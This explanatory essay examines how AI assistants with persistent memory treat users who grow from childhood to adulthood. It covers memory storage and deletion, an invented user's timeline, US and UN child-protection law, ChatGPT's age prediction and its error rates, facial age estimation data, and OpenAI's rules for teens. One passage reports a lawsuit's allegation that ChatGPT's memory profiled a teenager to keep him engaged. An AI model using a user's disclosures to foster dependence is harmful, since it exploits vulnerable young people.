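# How AI assistants with long-term memory should change as a young user grows up

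## What changes when an assistant knows someone from childhood to adulthood

An AI assistant has persistent memory when it keeps information about a user and uses it across separate conversations. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all offer some version of this, and some of their users are children or teenagers. A child who talks to an assistant at 9 and still talks to it at 18 is by then a very different person, and the law treats her differently. But the notes stored about her at 9 stay the same unless they are rewritten or deleted.

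When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was excited about "AI systems that get to know you over your life." Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, objects that people rarely know one another for a lifetime, which limits how much influence any one person can gain. Parents are an exception, but they don't keep a word-for-word record of their conversations with their children.

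No one has yet grown from childhood to adulthood with a chatbot that remembers them. OpenAI launched its memory feature in 2024, so a user who turned 13 that spring is 15 now. No published study appears to follow one real user with one assistant over the whole period. The evidence is piecemeal and comes from company documents, laboratory experiments, simulations, lawsuits and privacy statutes.

### How persistent memory works

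By default, a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, which normally holds only the current chat. Persistent memory stores text outside that window and puts some of it back when it might be useful.

The company stores the user's chats, and software draws notes from them in one of two forms. A saved memory is a single fact, such as "is vegetarian," that stays until someone deletes it. A memory summary is a longer description of the user that the system writes from past chats and revises over time. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes a move from saved facts toward a summary rewritten in the background, partly because saved facts go out of date. When the user types a new question, the system picks out stored pieces that look relevant and places them in the context window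 beside the question. If a vegetarian user asks for a dinner recipe, the model receives the saved fact along with the request and should suggest a recipe without meat. Tailoring means changing an answer in this way, because of what the system remembers or infers about the user.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the stored material can include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Researchers call this kind of storage external memory. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from internal memory, which is held in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in its temporary state while it runs. They list lifelong personalization among the field's open problems.

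The model's rules and the user's memory are separate, which matters for a user who is growing up. The rules come from training, instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, filters on inputs and outputs, and account settings. The memory is a text file about one person. A company can move an account from its teenage rules to its adult rules overnight without changing that file. A 15-year-old can also delete every memory and still be under teen protections, the stricter rules and limits that an assistant applies to users it treats as under 18.

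The separation between a user's stored memories, the company's rules and the model itself is incomplete in two ways. First, remembered text and company instructions appear in the same context window, so a memory can change an answer even when no rule has changed. For example, an assistant may answer a question about fasting differently if a stored memory mentions anorexia. Second, training can carry remembered information into the model. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off. Deleting a memory afterward does not by itself retrain the model.

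Deleting a fact is also complicated, because it can be stored in several places. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory does not delete the chat. An option labeled "Don't mention this again" makes the system refer to a fact less often but does not delete the source. Turning memory off also leaves the chats in place, and the system may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on. So if a teenager keeps memory off until she is 18 and then turns it on, the system can read any old chats still in her history.

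### An invented user

No real case covers the whole period, so this section uses an invented one, Hannah's. Nothing in her story comes from a real person's records.

| Age | What happens to Hannah | What companies may hold afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | She talks to the family's smart speaker about homework and, now and then, about being lonely at school | Recordings or transcripts, under a parent's account |
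| 13 | She opens her own chatbot account and types in her birth date | A declared age, meaning one that nobody has checked, and her chats |
| 14 | She tells the chatbot that she has an eating disorder | The same disclosure in a chat, a saved memory and a summary |
| 16 | She recovers | A stale memory, once true and now false, unless something updates it |
| 18 | She becomes an adult | All of the above, unless someone has deleted it |

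Her speaker and her chatbot may well come from different companies, in which case no single memory covers all nine years. If one company makes both, whether it combines the two histories depends on how it links accounts.

### Three things that can change with age

The most visible change is in what the assistant will discuss or do. For example, a California law signed in September 2026 imposes time limits on minors' use of chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Neither requirement depends on the chatbot having a memory.

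Control of the account, meaning the power to change settings, see or delete what the company has stored, and consent to its collection, can change separately. On ChatGPT, a parent or guardian with a linked teen account can manage some of the teenager's memory settings. Parental control is hardly controversial for a 9-year-old using a kitchen speaker, but it gets difficult at 14. A parent who could read the stored notes would learn about Hannah's eating disorder, which might get her treated sooner. But if Hannah had known a parent could read them, she might have told nobody.

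Another question is which old memories the assistant may use. The California law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. The lawsuit that followed his death alleges that ChatGPT's memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" about him and built a psychological profile that kept him engaged. Ireri, who recounts the complaint, adds that it is hard to draw a firm causal link between memory features and harm. That caution seems right, but the allegation shows why lawmakers might want a rule about memory itself as well as rules about topics.

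On October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars companies from offering certain "unsafe" chatbot features to anyone they know to be under 18, or to any user whose age they have not checked by a permitted method. One of those features is using information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. On a plain reading, the law covers general assistants as well as products sold as companions. It exempts narrow tools, such as a customer service bot that cannot talk about anything else.

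Suppose the rule had been in force when Hannah was 14. She tells the chatbot about her eating disorder in March, and in April she asks it for a very low-calorie meal plan. The chatbot could not use the March conversation to keep her engaged or to press on a sore point, which is presumably what the lawmakers wanted to prevent. It also could not use that conversation as a reason to refuse the meal plan. The clause has no safety exception, whereas OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of a user's context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned memory off. New York's attorney general and the courts will have to decide how the two fit together, and the law's wording won't make that easy. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, says in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several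 of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, and "matters personal to the user" could cover almost anything a teenager types.

The clause also governs how an assistant uses data, not how long the company keeps it, so it doesn't require the company to delete what a minor disclosed. Once Hannah turned 18 and passed an age check, the restriction would lift. If the company still had her conversations about her illness from four years earlier, they would all become usable at once.

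### Where 13 and 18 come from

The two birthdays that matter most to assistants come from different branches of law, and neither had chatbots in view.

The usual minimum age of 13 for online accounts stems from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), an American privacy law passed by Congress in 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, explains to parents in *The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA)* that it aims to keep children under 13 from sharing personal information online without their parents' express approval. Thirteen became the usual sign-up age because many online services found it simpler to refuse younger children an ordinary account than to collect that approval.

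The age limit of 13 came from concerns about commerce. According to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Congress followed an existing distinction between children of 12 and under, who are "particularly vulnerable to overreaching by marketers," and older ones, for whom more flexible protections might be enough. Younger children might also not understand the privacy risks. The number was a compromise. Senator Ed Markey, who helped write the law, had wanted to require parental consent for everyone aged 16 and younger. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, he later told reporters, "It was too young and I knew it was too young then." The Berkman Klein Center's *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (2019) describes a 2010 paper in which researchers at the Harvard center found that parents and young people misunderstood the age limit, and that most had no idea it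 concerned privacy. Families could easily take the limit as a judgment, which nobody made, that a 13-year-old is ready for whatever a service offers.

The age of majority, when parents' legal authority ends and a person can make contracts alone, is 18 in most American states and much of the world. Article 1 of the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child defines a child as anyone under 18 unless national law sets majority earlier. New York's chatbot law uses the same age.

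COPPA stops protecting Hannah when she turns 13, five years before she becomes an adult. She makes her most sensitive disclosure at 14. General consumer law still applies then, including the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but the company doesn't need a parent's approval for what it collects.

Legislators have started to fill that gap, but they disagree on the age limits. California's new law on "addictive" social media features sets the limit at 16. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that the Senate had passed a bill extending COPPA's restrictions to ages 13 to 16 unless the teenagers themselves consent. The House has also passed a bill. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, it would raise the "child" threshold to under 14 and create a "teen" category from 14 to 17. On the day she opened her account, Hannah would still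 count as a child under the House bill but could consent for herself under the Senate's.

### Evolving capacities

International children's rights law treats growing up as gradual, rather than as a change that happens on a fixed birthday. Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to respect parents' right and duty to guide their child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities." As the child grows more capable, the guidance should loosen.

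*General comment No. 25* (2021) applies the idea of children's evolving capacities to digital services. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which oversees the treaty, wrote it after consulting 709 children in 28 countries. The Committee describes evolving capacities as a "gradual acquisition of competencies, understanding and agency," notes that they develop unevenly across areas of activity, and says states should ensure that digital services suit them. A 14-year-old might be able to judge a chatbot's help with algebra but not what a lasting record of her illness could mean at 25.

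The Committee says that when a company asks for consent to process a child's data, the consent should come from the child or a parent, depending on the child's age and capacity. Children and parents should both be able to see stored data, correct what is inaccurate or outdated, and delete what a company holds unlawfully or unnecessarily. The Committee also wants parents to respect a child's growing autonomy and privacy, which is hard to reconcile with giving them access to everything, and it does not specify the age at which the child's privacy should take priority over the parents' access. It also warns that intrusions on a child's privacy can have consequences later in life.

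Both the user's current age and her age when she disclosed something matter to how an old memory is handled, but the thresholds leave out her age at disclosure. New York's clause depends on her current age and how many hours have passed. The Committee's concern stays attached to the data as she grows up, and on that view, what Hannah said at 14 might deserve special handling when she is 30.

The general comment guides governments and does not bind companies. The United States, where the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Alexa and Character.AI are based, has never ratified the Convention. Capacity is also harder to apply than an age limit, which is the same for everyone and leaves little room for dispute. An assistant with years of a teenager's chats could perhaps estimate her maturity, but only by profiling her more closely, and the Committee names emotional analytics and inference among the practices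 that can interfere with a child's freedom of thought. Age bands, like those in the United Kingdom's Children's Code, are a compromise between going by age and going by capacity. Campaigners generally want both. In a joint letter marking five years of the general comment, 5Rights Foundation (2026) and its co-signatories urged states to protect everyone under 18 while recognizing children's evolving capacities.

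### What the cases have to answer

Applied to Hannah, the problem breaks into questions that evidence can address:

- How does a company find out that she is 13, or that she has turned 18, and how often does it get this wrong?
- Which rules does the assistant apply to her as a teenager, and what becomes of those rules, and of her parents' control, on her eighteenth birthday?
- Two years after she recovers, does the system still describe her as ill?
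- When an assistant does use what it remembers about her, do its answers get better, or does it start telling her what she wants to hear?
- What happens to the things she said at 9 and at 14 if nobody acts, and can she get rid of them if she tries?

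## How ChatGPT estimates a user's age, and how often such estimates are wrong

ChatGPT's teen protections cover Hannah only if OpenAI treats her account as a minor's. OpenAI starts with the birth date she enters when she signs up. Software then estimates whether she is under 18 from how she uses the account. If it classifies her as under 18, OpenAI places her in ChatGPT for Teens, the version with these protections, whatever birth date she gave. An adult placed there by mistake can get out by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages for OpenAI.

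OpenAI announced this plan in September 2025 and began using age prediction in January 2026. It launched ChatGPT for Teens that August.

### The birth date a child types

A declared age is easy to fake. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, testers had to give an age for every account they opened but never had to prove it. The institute is an arm of the advocacy group Common Sense Media.

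ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13, so a 10-year-old who wants an account has a reason to add at least three years to her age. If she adds three, the account will list her as 18 when she is 15, and she will get the adult version three years early unless another check detects the error.

Suppose Hannah had done this, opening her account at 10 instead of 13. At 14, when she tells the chatbot about her eating disorder, the account lists her as 17 and the teen protections still apply. A year later she is still ill, but OpenAI's records list her as an adult and the protections end. The change happens automatically, and her parents might never hear of it. The more years a child adds to her age, the earlier she loses the protections. A 12-year-old who adds one year loses only the last year of protection, and a child who claims to be 18 at the start never has any.

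Ofcom, the British communications regulator, does not accept self-declaration as a "highly effective" age check under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, according to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026). Self-declaration still works for teenagers who tell the truth. A teenager who enters her real birth date goes straight into the teen version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, so no software has to estimate her age. The other methods are mainly for teenagers who lie about their age.

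### What the prediction looks at

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists the signals ChatGPT uses to estimate a user's age: how long the account has existed, the hours when the user is usually active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI does not publish how much weight each signal gets. Using the stated age is reasonable because many people tell the truth, but a child's lie about their age then feeds into the system meant to detect it.

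The system classifies users as under or over 18. OpenAI does not describe a separate estimate of whether a user is under 13. If the system correctly identifies a 10-year-old as a minor, she gets the version designed for ages 13 to 17, even though she is too young to be allowed on ChatGPT.

OpenAI warns that a later age prediction may move a user from the adult version to the teen version, even if she gave an adult birth date at sign-up. Her account stays open, and she gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. In the version of Hannah's story with the false birth date, this is the only automatic step that could put her back under teen protections at 15.

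OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) acknowledged that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age" and said that the company would default to the under-18 version whenever it was not confident about a user's age or had incomplete information. It is hard to see how OpenAI could apply this rule literally, because it has almost no information about a new account and would have to put every new adult into the teen version. The institute's testers got the adult version when they registered new accounts as 19-year-olds, so typing an adult birth date is evidently enough to get it at first.

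### The selfie and the identity document

Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. With a document, it reads the date of birth and checks that the selfie matches the photo. With only a selfie, it has no date of birth to read and can only estimate the user's age from their face, although OpenAI calls this age verification too.

OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once she has verified it, so a later wrong guess can't move an adult back to the teen version. But if the face check mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the age prediction that might have identified her as a minor at 17 no longer runs. OpenAI's help page doesn't state what estimated age counts as a pass, so nobody outside the company can work out how often this happens.

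### How often the prediction is wrong

The only public error rate comes from a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* story about OpenAI's plans for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. According to Engadget's summary of the story, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the age-estimation system was at one point misclassifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

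The words "at one point" mean that the 12% may describe a version that OpenAI has since replaced. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same figure without those words, which makes it sound like a fixed property of the product. Neither account explains which minors OpenAI measured. If many of them had typed their real ages, the system had an easy clue, and the miss rate among children who lied would be higher than 12%.

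Engadget notes that about 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so such an error rate would have let millions of minors into erotic chats. This assumes that every teenager's access depended on the age prediction. It doesn't for those who state their real age, so the number would be smaller, though perhaps still in the millions.

In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how accurately the system performed in testing. OpenAI had also given no figures for how many minors the system identifies or how many of those return to the adult version. Child-safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* disagreed about the product's merits, but all wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended it to families.

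The Youth AI Safety Institute has since tested ChatGPT's age estimates. Its testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them places. None of the accounts moved to the teen version.

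The testers then stopped hinting and wrote that they were 13 and in middle school. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes a reply that reflected this: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The accounts still stayed in the adult version, and the testers saw no extra safeguards and no request to verify their age.

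So the language model that wrote the answers could use the stated age, while the system that sets the account's category either did not receive it or gave it too little weight. OpenAI's phrase "general topics" might mean coarse labels such as "schoolwork," which would leave out sentences like "I'm 13." Repeated statements like that, across chats full of middle-school homework, are about as good a clue to age as text can offer, though a single one might come from a novelist writing in a child's voice or a parent pasting in a daughter's question. OpenAI has promised to default to the teen version when it lacks confidence, so it should at least have treated these accounts as uncertain.

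The testers had memory switched on, so an assistant could store "is 13 years old" in its notes on a user and adjust its explanations to that age while the account still has the settings for a 19-year-old. Youth AI Safety Institute staff worry that parents who see such age-aware replies will take them as proof that the teen protections are on.

The test can't provide an error rate because it covered only a few accounts, all of them new, and people pretending to be 13 typed about 140 prompts a day, which few real 13-year-olds would do. Since predictions change over time, an account that stays in the adult version for a week might still switch after two months. Fowler, who works with the institute, replies that seven days is a long time for a child to go without protections. I think the test is strong evidence that the system can be slow and can ignore plain statements of age, but only weak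 evidence of how the system would estimate Hannah's age from several years of her chats.

For Hannah, who would bring years of chats rather than a week's, the second of those matters more.

The system also misclassifies adults as teenagers, but nobody has published a count of these errors. After the January launch, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had been put in the teen version. TechRadar suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage subjects trigger the error, but that is a guess based on OpenAI's description of the signals. Complaints on Reddit show that adults get flagged but not how often, because adults whom the system classified correctly had no reason to post.

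### What the error rates do to a million accounts

Even a fairly accurate predictor will wrongly flag many adults as minors, because most accounts belong to adults. Suppose that 100,000 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These rates are invented, although the 12% matches the Journal's figure.

| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adult | Total |
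|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88,000 | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 133,000 | 867,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system gives the adult version to 12,000 minors. It flags 133,000 accounts as belonging to minors, but 45,000 of those (34%) belong to adults. The system is right about 95% of adults, but there are nine adults for every minor, so the 5% it gets wrong are still a large share of the flagged accounts.

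OpenAI can trade one error for the other by changing the level of confidence required to treat someone as an adult. Suppose a more cautious setting misses only 4% of minors but flags 15% of adults. The system would then miss 4,000 minors instead of 12,000, but it would flag 135,000 adults, who would make up 58% of everyone flagged. A policy of "when unsure, choose the teen version" has the same effect, with fewer minors missed and more adults flagged.

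Adults make up a larger share of the users flagged as minors when some teenagers have already given their real ages. If 60,000 of the 100,000 minors did so, they are already in the teen version, and the software has to find the other 40,000 among 940,000 users who claim to be adults. At the original rates, it would catch 35,200 of them and flag the same 45,000 adults, so 56% of the people it moved to the teen version would be adults. A company could therefore report good accuracy across all its users and still be wrong about most of those it reclassifies.

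### How well software reads age from a face

Much better public data exists on facial age estimation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, runs a permanent evaluation to which developers anywhere can submit software. According to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST runs each algorithm on about eleven million photographs of people whose ages it knows and compares the estimates with the true ages. The photographs come from American arrests, visa applications in Mexico, immigration offices and border crossings.

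Accuracy is usually reported as the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate is too high or too low. In the August 2025 edition of the report, the best result for people aged 18 to 24 was 1.9 years, on arrest photographs. The worst was 10.5 years, on visa photographs, from an algorithm whose error on the arrest photographs was only 2.8 years, so accuracy depends on the conditions in which a photograph is taken as well as on the software. The first six algorithms also did worse on border officers' webcam pictures than on office portraits of similar people. A selfie taken in a bedroom is probably more like the webcam pictures.

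The software is improving, though slowly by the standards of the rest of AI. On one set of visa photographs, the best average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. NIST's "Challenge 25" scores, which measure how often an algorithm wrongly lets someone through when the threshold is 25, show more recent gains. The best score in the first round was 4.7% on immigration office photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST*. By May 2026 it was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Some of NIST's figures for 14- to 17-year-olds were already below 1% in August 2025, so NIST must calculate them differently, and the two sets are not comparable. No single product is best. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on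 the use case*, reports that the rankings change with the age threshold, the image resolution and the people in the pictures.

Children's ages are harder to estimate. For ages 13 to 16, the average errors in the first round ran from about 2.5 to 5.2 years, and even an error of 2.5 years covers most of the gap between 13 and 16. Rijo reports that Ofcom has noted that current methods separate adults from minors reasonably well, but far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Some American bills and California's social media law set limits at 14 or 16, but a selfie mostly can't show which side of those limits a child is on.

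Errors also differ between groups. In NIST's first report, every algorithm had larger errors for women than for men. The differences by region of birth were larger. One algorithm wrongly judged 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe to be 25 or older, compared with 84% of those born in West Africa. A company that relied on it would have withheld teen protections from most of the 17-year-old West African boys it checked. In the August 2025 edition, an algorithm from Dermalog judged 3.4% of boys aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older, compared with 16.7% of girls. For an algorithm from Idemia, the figures were 0.2% and 0.9%, so a company can avoid the largest gaps by choosing its algorithm carefully. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that the gaps were shrinking in the newest submissions.

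None of these numbers measures ChatGPT's selfie check. The August 2025 edition lists no algorithm under Persona's name, and Persona may in any case use its software differently. NIST tests algorithms on archived photographs. It does not test live sessions, in which a person can retry with better lighting, or the effects of makeup and disguises. Unlike the people in visa photographs, a 15-year-old who wants the adult version has a motive to try all of these.

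### Where to set the pass mark

Even a small average error puts some people near the age limit on the wrong side of it. Suppose estimates follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centered on a person's true age, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, so about two-thirds fall within 2.5 years of that age. The average error is then 2.0 years, roughly NIST's best result.

A person who has just turned 17 passes a test set at 18 if the software overestimates her age by at least one year, or 0.4 standard deviations, which happens 34% of the time. If the pass mark is 21, the software has to overestimate by at least four years, or 1.6 standard deviations, and only about 5% of 17-year-olds pass. But that pass mark also fails about 65% of 20-year-olds, who are adults.

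| True age | Pass at 18 | Pass at 21 | Pass at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 17 | 34% | 5% | 0.07% |
| 18 | 50% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 79% | 34% | 2% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 95% | 50% |

The row for 18 shows a problem for users who grow up with an assistant. On her eighteenth birthday, Hannah would have an even chance of passing the most lenient test and almost no chance of passing the strictest. A selfie works best for people well past the age limit, so someone who has just reached it needs a document or a birth date that the company already trusts.

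Large errors are also more common than a bell curve implies. The table gives a 17-year-old less than one chance in a thousand of passing for 25. Yet Idemia's algorithm, one of the better ones, made that mistake for nearly 1% of girls between 14 and 17, most of whom were younger than the table's 17-year-old or only a little older.

Companies that sell age checks usually deal with this by setting the pass mark well above the legal limit and sending everyone below it to a stronger check, such as a document. For a limit of 18, the mark is commonly 25. Rijo reports NIST figures for one vendor in which raising the mark from 25 to 31 cut wrong passes from 2.9% to 0.3%, but increased the share of adults who had to take a further step from about 8% to 20%.

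### Objections to checking ages

The main complaint about age checks is that everyone has to give up some privacy so that the company can find the minors. In its September 2025 announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI acknowledged that identity checks are "a privacy compromise for adults" but judged the tradeoff worth making. Some users disagreed, including one quoted by TechRadar who promised to cancel the subscription and delete the account if OpenAI ever asked for a selfie.

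OpenAI replies that it keeps little data. It says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and that OpenAI never receives either. Early in the year, TechRadar described Persona as passing back only a yes or no, but according to the current help page, OpenAI receives and stores the user's date of birth or an age prediction. Storing the date makes sense for a service that has to know when a teenager turns 18.

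Facial age estimation can in principle protect privacy, because the software does not need to identify the person and no one needs to keep the picture. But users have to trust the company to delete it, since they can't check.

Predicting age from behavior is convenient because users don't have to provide anything, but the software profiles every eligible account in the background, including those of adults. The UN Committee's concern about inference therefore applies here. OpenAI says on a help page that people who don't want this can verify their age instead, if the option is available to them, but that the option does not appear for accounts already identified as 18 or older. An adult whom the software classifies correctly may therefore not see the option and would have to email an objection.

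Another worry is that an adult who looks young and has no accepted document could fail the selfie check and have no other way to prove her age. This would harm her less on ChatGPT than on a site that locks people out, because she would keep her account and lose only the adult version. The harm may grow once New York's law takes effect, because adults whose age nobody has checked will lose some features too.

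In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues against checking every user's age. Ambrose wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer a "child flag" that a parent would set once on the child's device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block underage users from that content. Chatbot companies would not collect any new data, and adults would not notice a change.

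This looks better than anything OpenAI does now for a 9-year-old whose parents set up her tablet. It would also prevent many false birth dates, because the parent would answer the question instead of the child. But the flag is optional, so it does nothing for children whose parents never set it, and a teenager can borrow an unflagged laptop. Somebody also has to remove the flag at the right time, unless the device also stores a birth date.

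The argument for stronger age checks is that the alternatives leave too many minors unprotected. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that OpenAI's move toward erotica makes scalable age checks urgent, whether they use documents or prediction. That seems right for erotica, where mistaking a child for an adult exposes her to material no one thinks she should have, but it is less obvious for homework help. How intrusive an age check can justifiably be depends on what it unlocks, and ChatGPT uses one check for everything.

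### Checking for years, or knowing one date

An assistant that someone uses for nine years can estimate her age many times. If the errors were independent, averaging estimates from nine selfies would cut the standard deviation from 2.5 years to about 0.8, and the share of 17-year-olds wrongly estimated to be 18 or older would fall from 34% to about 12%.

The errors are probably not independent. NIST ran its first six algorithms on a decade of daily self-portraits by one person, who used the same technique throughout. Even in the best case, the estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years. Averaging would smooth out that variation. But Rijo reports that all six algorithms also overestimated the person's age by about five years, and averaging would not remove that bias, even over thousands of photos. Photos of one person can't show how common such a bias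 is.

Estimates based on behavior have the same weakness, because a teenager who asks about mortgages at midnight will look like an adult this year and next. Repeated estimates also give the system more chances to misjudge adults. If it wrongly flagged a random 5% of adults each year, 23% of them would have been put in the teen version at least once after five years. If the same adults' habits triggered the error every time, fewer adults would be affected, but they would be flagged repeatedly until they verified their age.

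A company that learned Hannah's real birth date when she was 13 would know her age from then on, including the day she turned 18, without further selfies or profiling. NIST also tests software that estimates a person's age with the help of an earlier photograph taken at a known age. A company would rarely need this for an account holder, because knowing her age on a particular day already gives her birth date to within a year. Getting the date early is difficult because OpenAI's verification is built for adults who want to leave the teen version, and a 13-year-old who told the truth about her age has no reason to go through it.

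Unlike a stored date, repeated prediction can reveal that the date is false or that the account has a new user. An 18-year-old might verify her age and then let her 12-year-old brother take over the account. OpenAI stops predicting after verification, so prediction would not reveal the change.

Neither facial age estimation nor prediction from behavior measures maturity. Developers train facial estimators on pictures labeled with people's ages, so even a perfect one would give only a person's age. OpenAI uses behavioral signals, such as what a person talks about and when, to guess whether a user is over or under 18, though these signals may seem closer to what the UN Committee means by evolving capacities. The system might take a 15-year-old for an adult because she writes like one, even if she lacks an adult's judgment, and it may flag a 19-year-old who likes teenage subjects, however mature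 her judgment is.

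## The rules ChatGPT applies to teenagers

Once OpenAI treats Hannah's account as a minor's, the same rules apply to her from age 13 through 17. Some govern what the model writes, and OpenAI publishes these in the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. Others are product features built around the model, such as alerts to parents. Either kind can fail while the other works. For example, ChatGPT might respond well to a girl in crisis while OpenAI fails to alert her parents.

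### The Under-18 Principles

OpenAI added a section on minors, the Under-18 Principles, to the Model Spec in December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments behind them. ChatGPT should put a teenager's safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals. It should point teenagers toward people and help offline. It should treat them as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults. It should make clear what they can expect from it.

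The rest of the Model Spec still applies to minors, so most questions about algebra or history need no special treatment. The principles call for extra care with suicide and self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, explicit material, drugs and dangerous activities, eating and body image, and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. On these subjects, ChatGPT should offer a safer alternative and encourage the teenager to talk to someone she trusts. If the danger is immediate, it should urge her to contact emergency services.

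In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its rules on how ChatGPT presents itself to minors. ChatGPT should not suggest that it has feelings for a young user, imply that it has a body, or claim to be conscious, and it should take care not to call itself the user's friend unprompted. In its launch announcement, OpenAI also ruled out romantic language and encouraging emotional dependence. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who advises the Youth AI Safety Institute, told Fowler that teenagers find it "powerfully rewarding" to feel understood and to belong, which makes them more sensitive to a chatbot that seems to care.

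OpenAI also lets teenagers adjust ChatGPT's tone, including how warm and enthusiastic it is. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that a warm tone can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the chatbot claims about itself. A rule against seeming affectionate is harder to write than a rule against specific statements.

These rules set out intended behavior, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as partly a target, not a claim that the models already meet it. The wording on minors given here dates from August. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it now includes guidance on how the model should use memories to understand what a person wants.

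### The same request at 16 and at 30

The Under-18 Principles rule out first-person violent role-play even when nothing graphic happens. If a 16-year-old asks ChatGPT to play a bandit who attacks them in a forest, it should therefore decline. It can probably play the bandit for a 30-year-old, because the general rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are meant to maximize users' autonomy where that is safe, and a bloodless sword fight is safe.

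Suppose a teenager and a 30-year-old have each been fainting, and each wants help hiding it from her mother. ChatGPT should not help a minor conceal symptoms from a trusted caregiver, so it should refuse the teenager and encourage her to tell someone. The 30-year-old is entitled to keep her health private. ChatGPT should still suggest that she see a doctor, but the rules for minors don't stop it from helping her word an excuse.

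The two answers should differ less if the request is for a very low-calorie meal plan, like the one Hannah asked for. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a short table of adult and teen settings, lists avoiding harm among the instructions for adults too. An adult might or might not get a plan with warnings, depending on how extreme the request was. A 14-year-old should not get such a plan and should be urged to talk to a parent or doctor.

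The rule about hiding symptoms is the hardest to defend for every age from 13 to 17. It makes good sense for a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, but ChatGPT must also apply it to a 17-year-old who wants to see a doctor before telling her parents, which is a more ordinary choice. The word "trusted" allows some exceptions, since a caregiver who hurts a child is not a trusted one.

### What the teen version adds

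According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. It is not a separate app or model.

ChatGPT's Study Mode gives hints and asks questions instead of handing over a solution. When a teenager seems to want a finished assignment, ChatGPT shows a reminder suggesting Study Mode. The teenager or a parent can also set Study Hours, a daily period when new chats start in Study Mode. ChatGPT also shows reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

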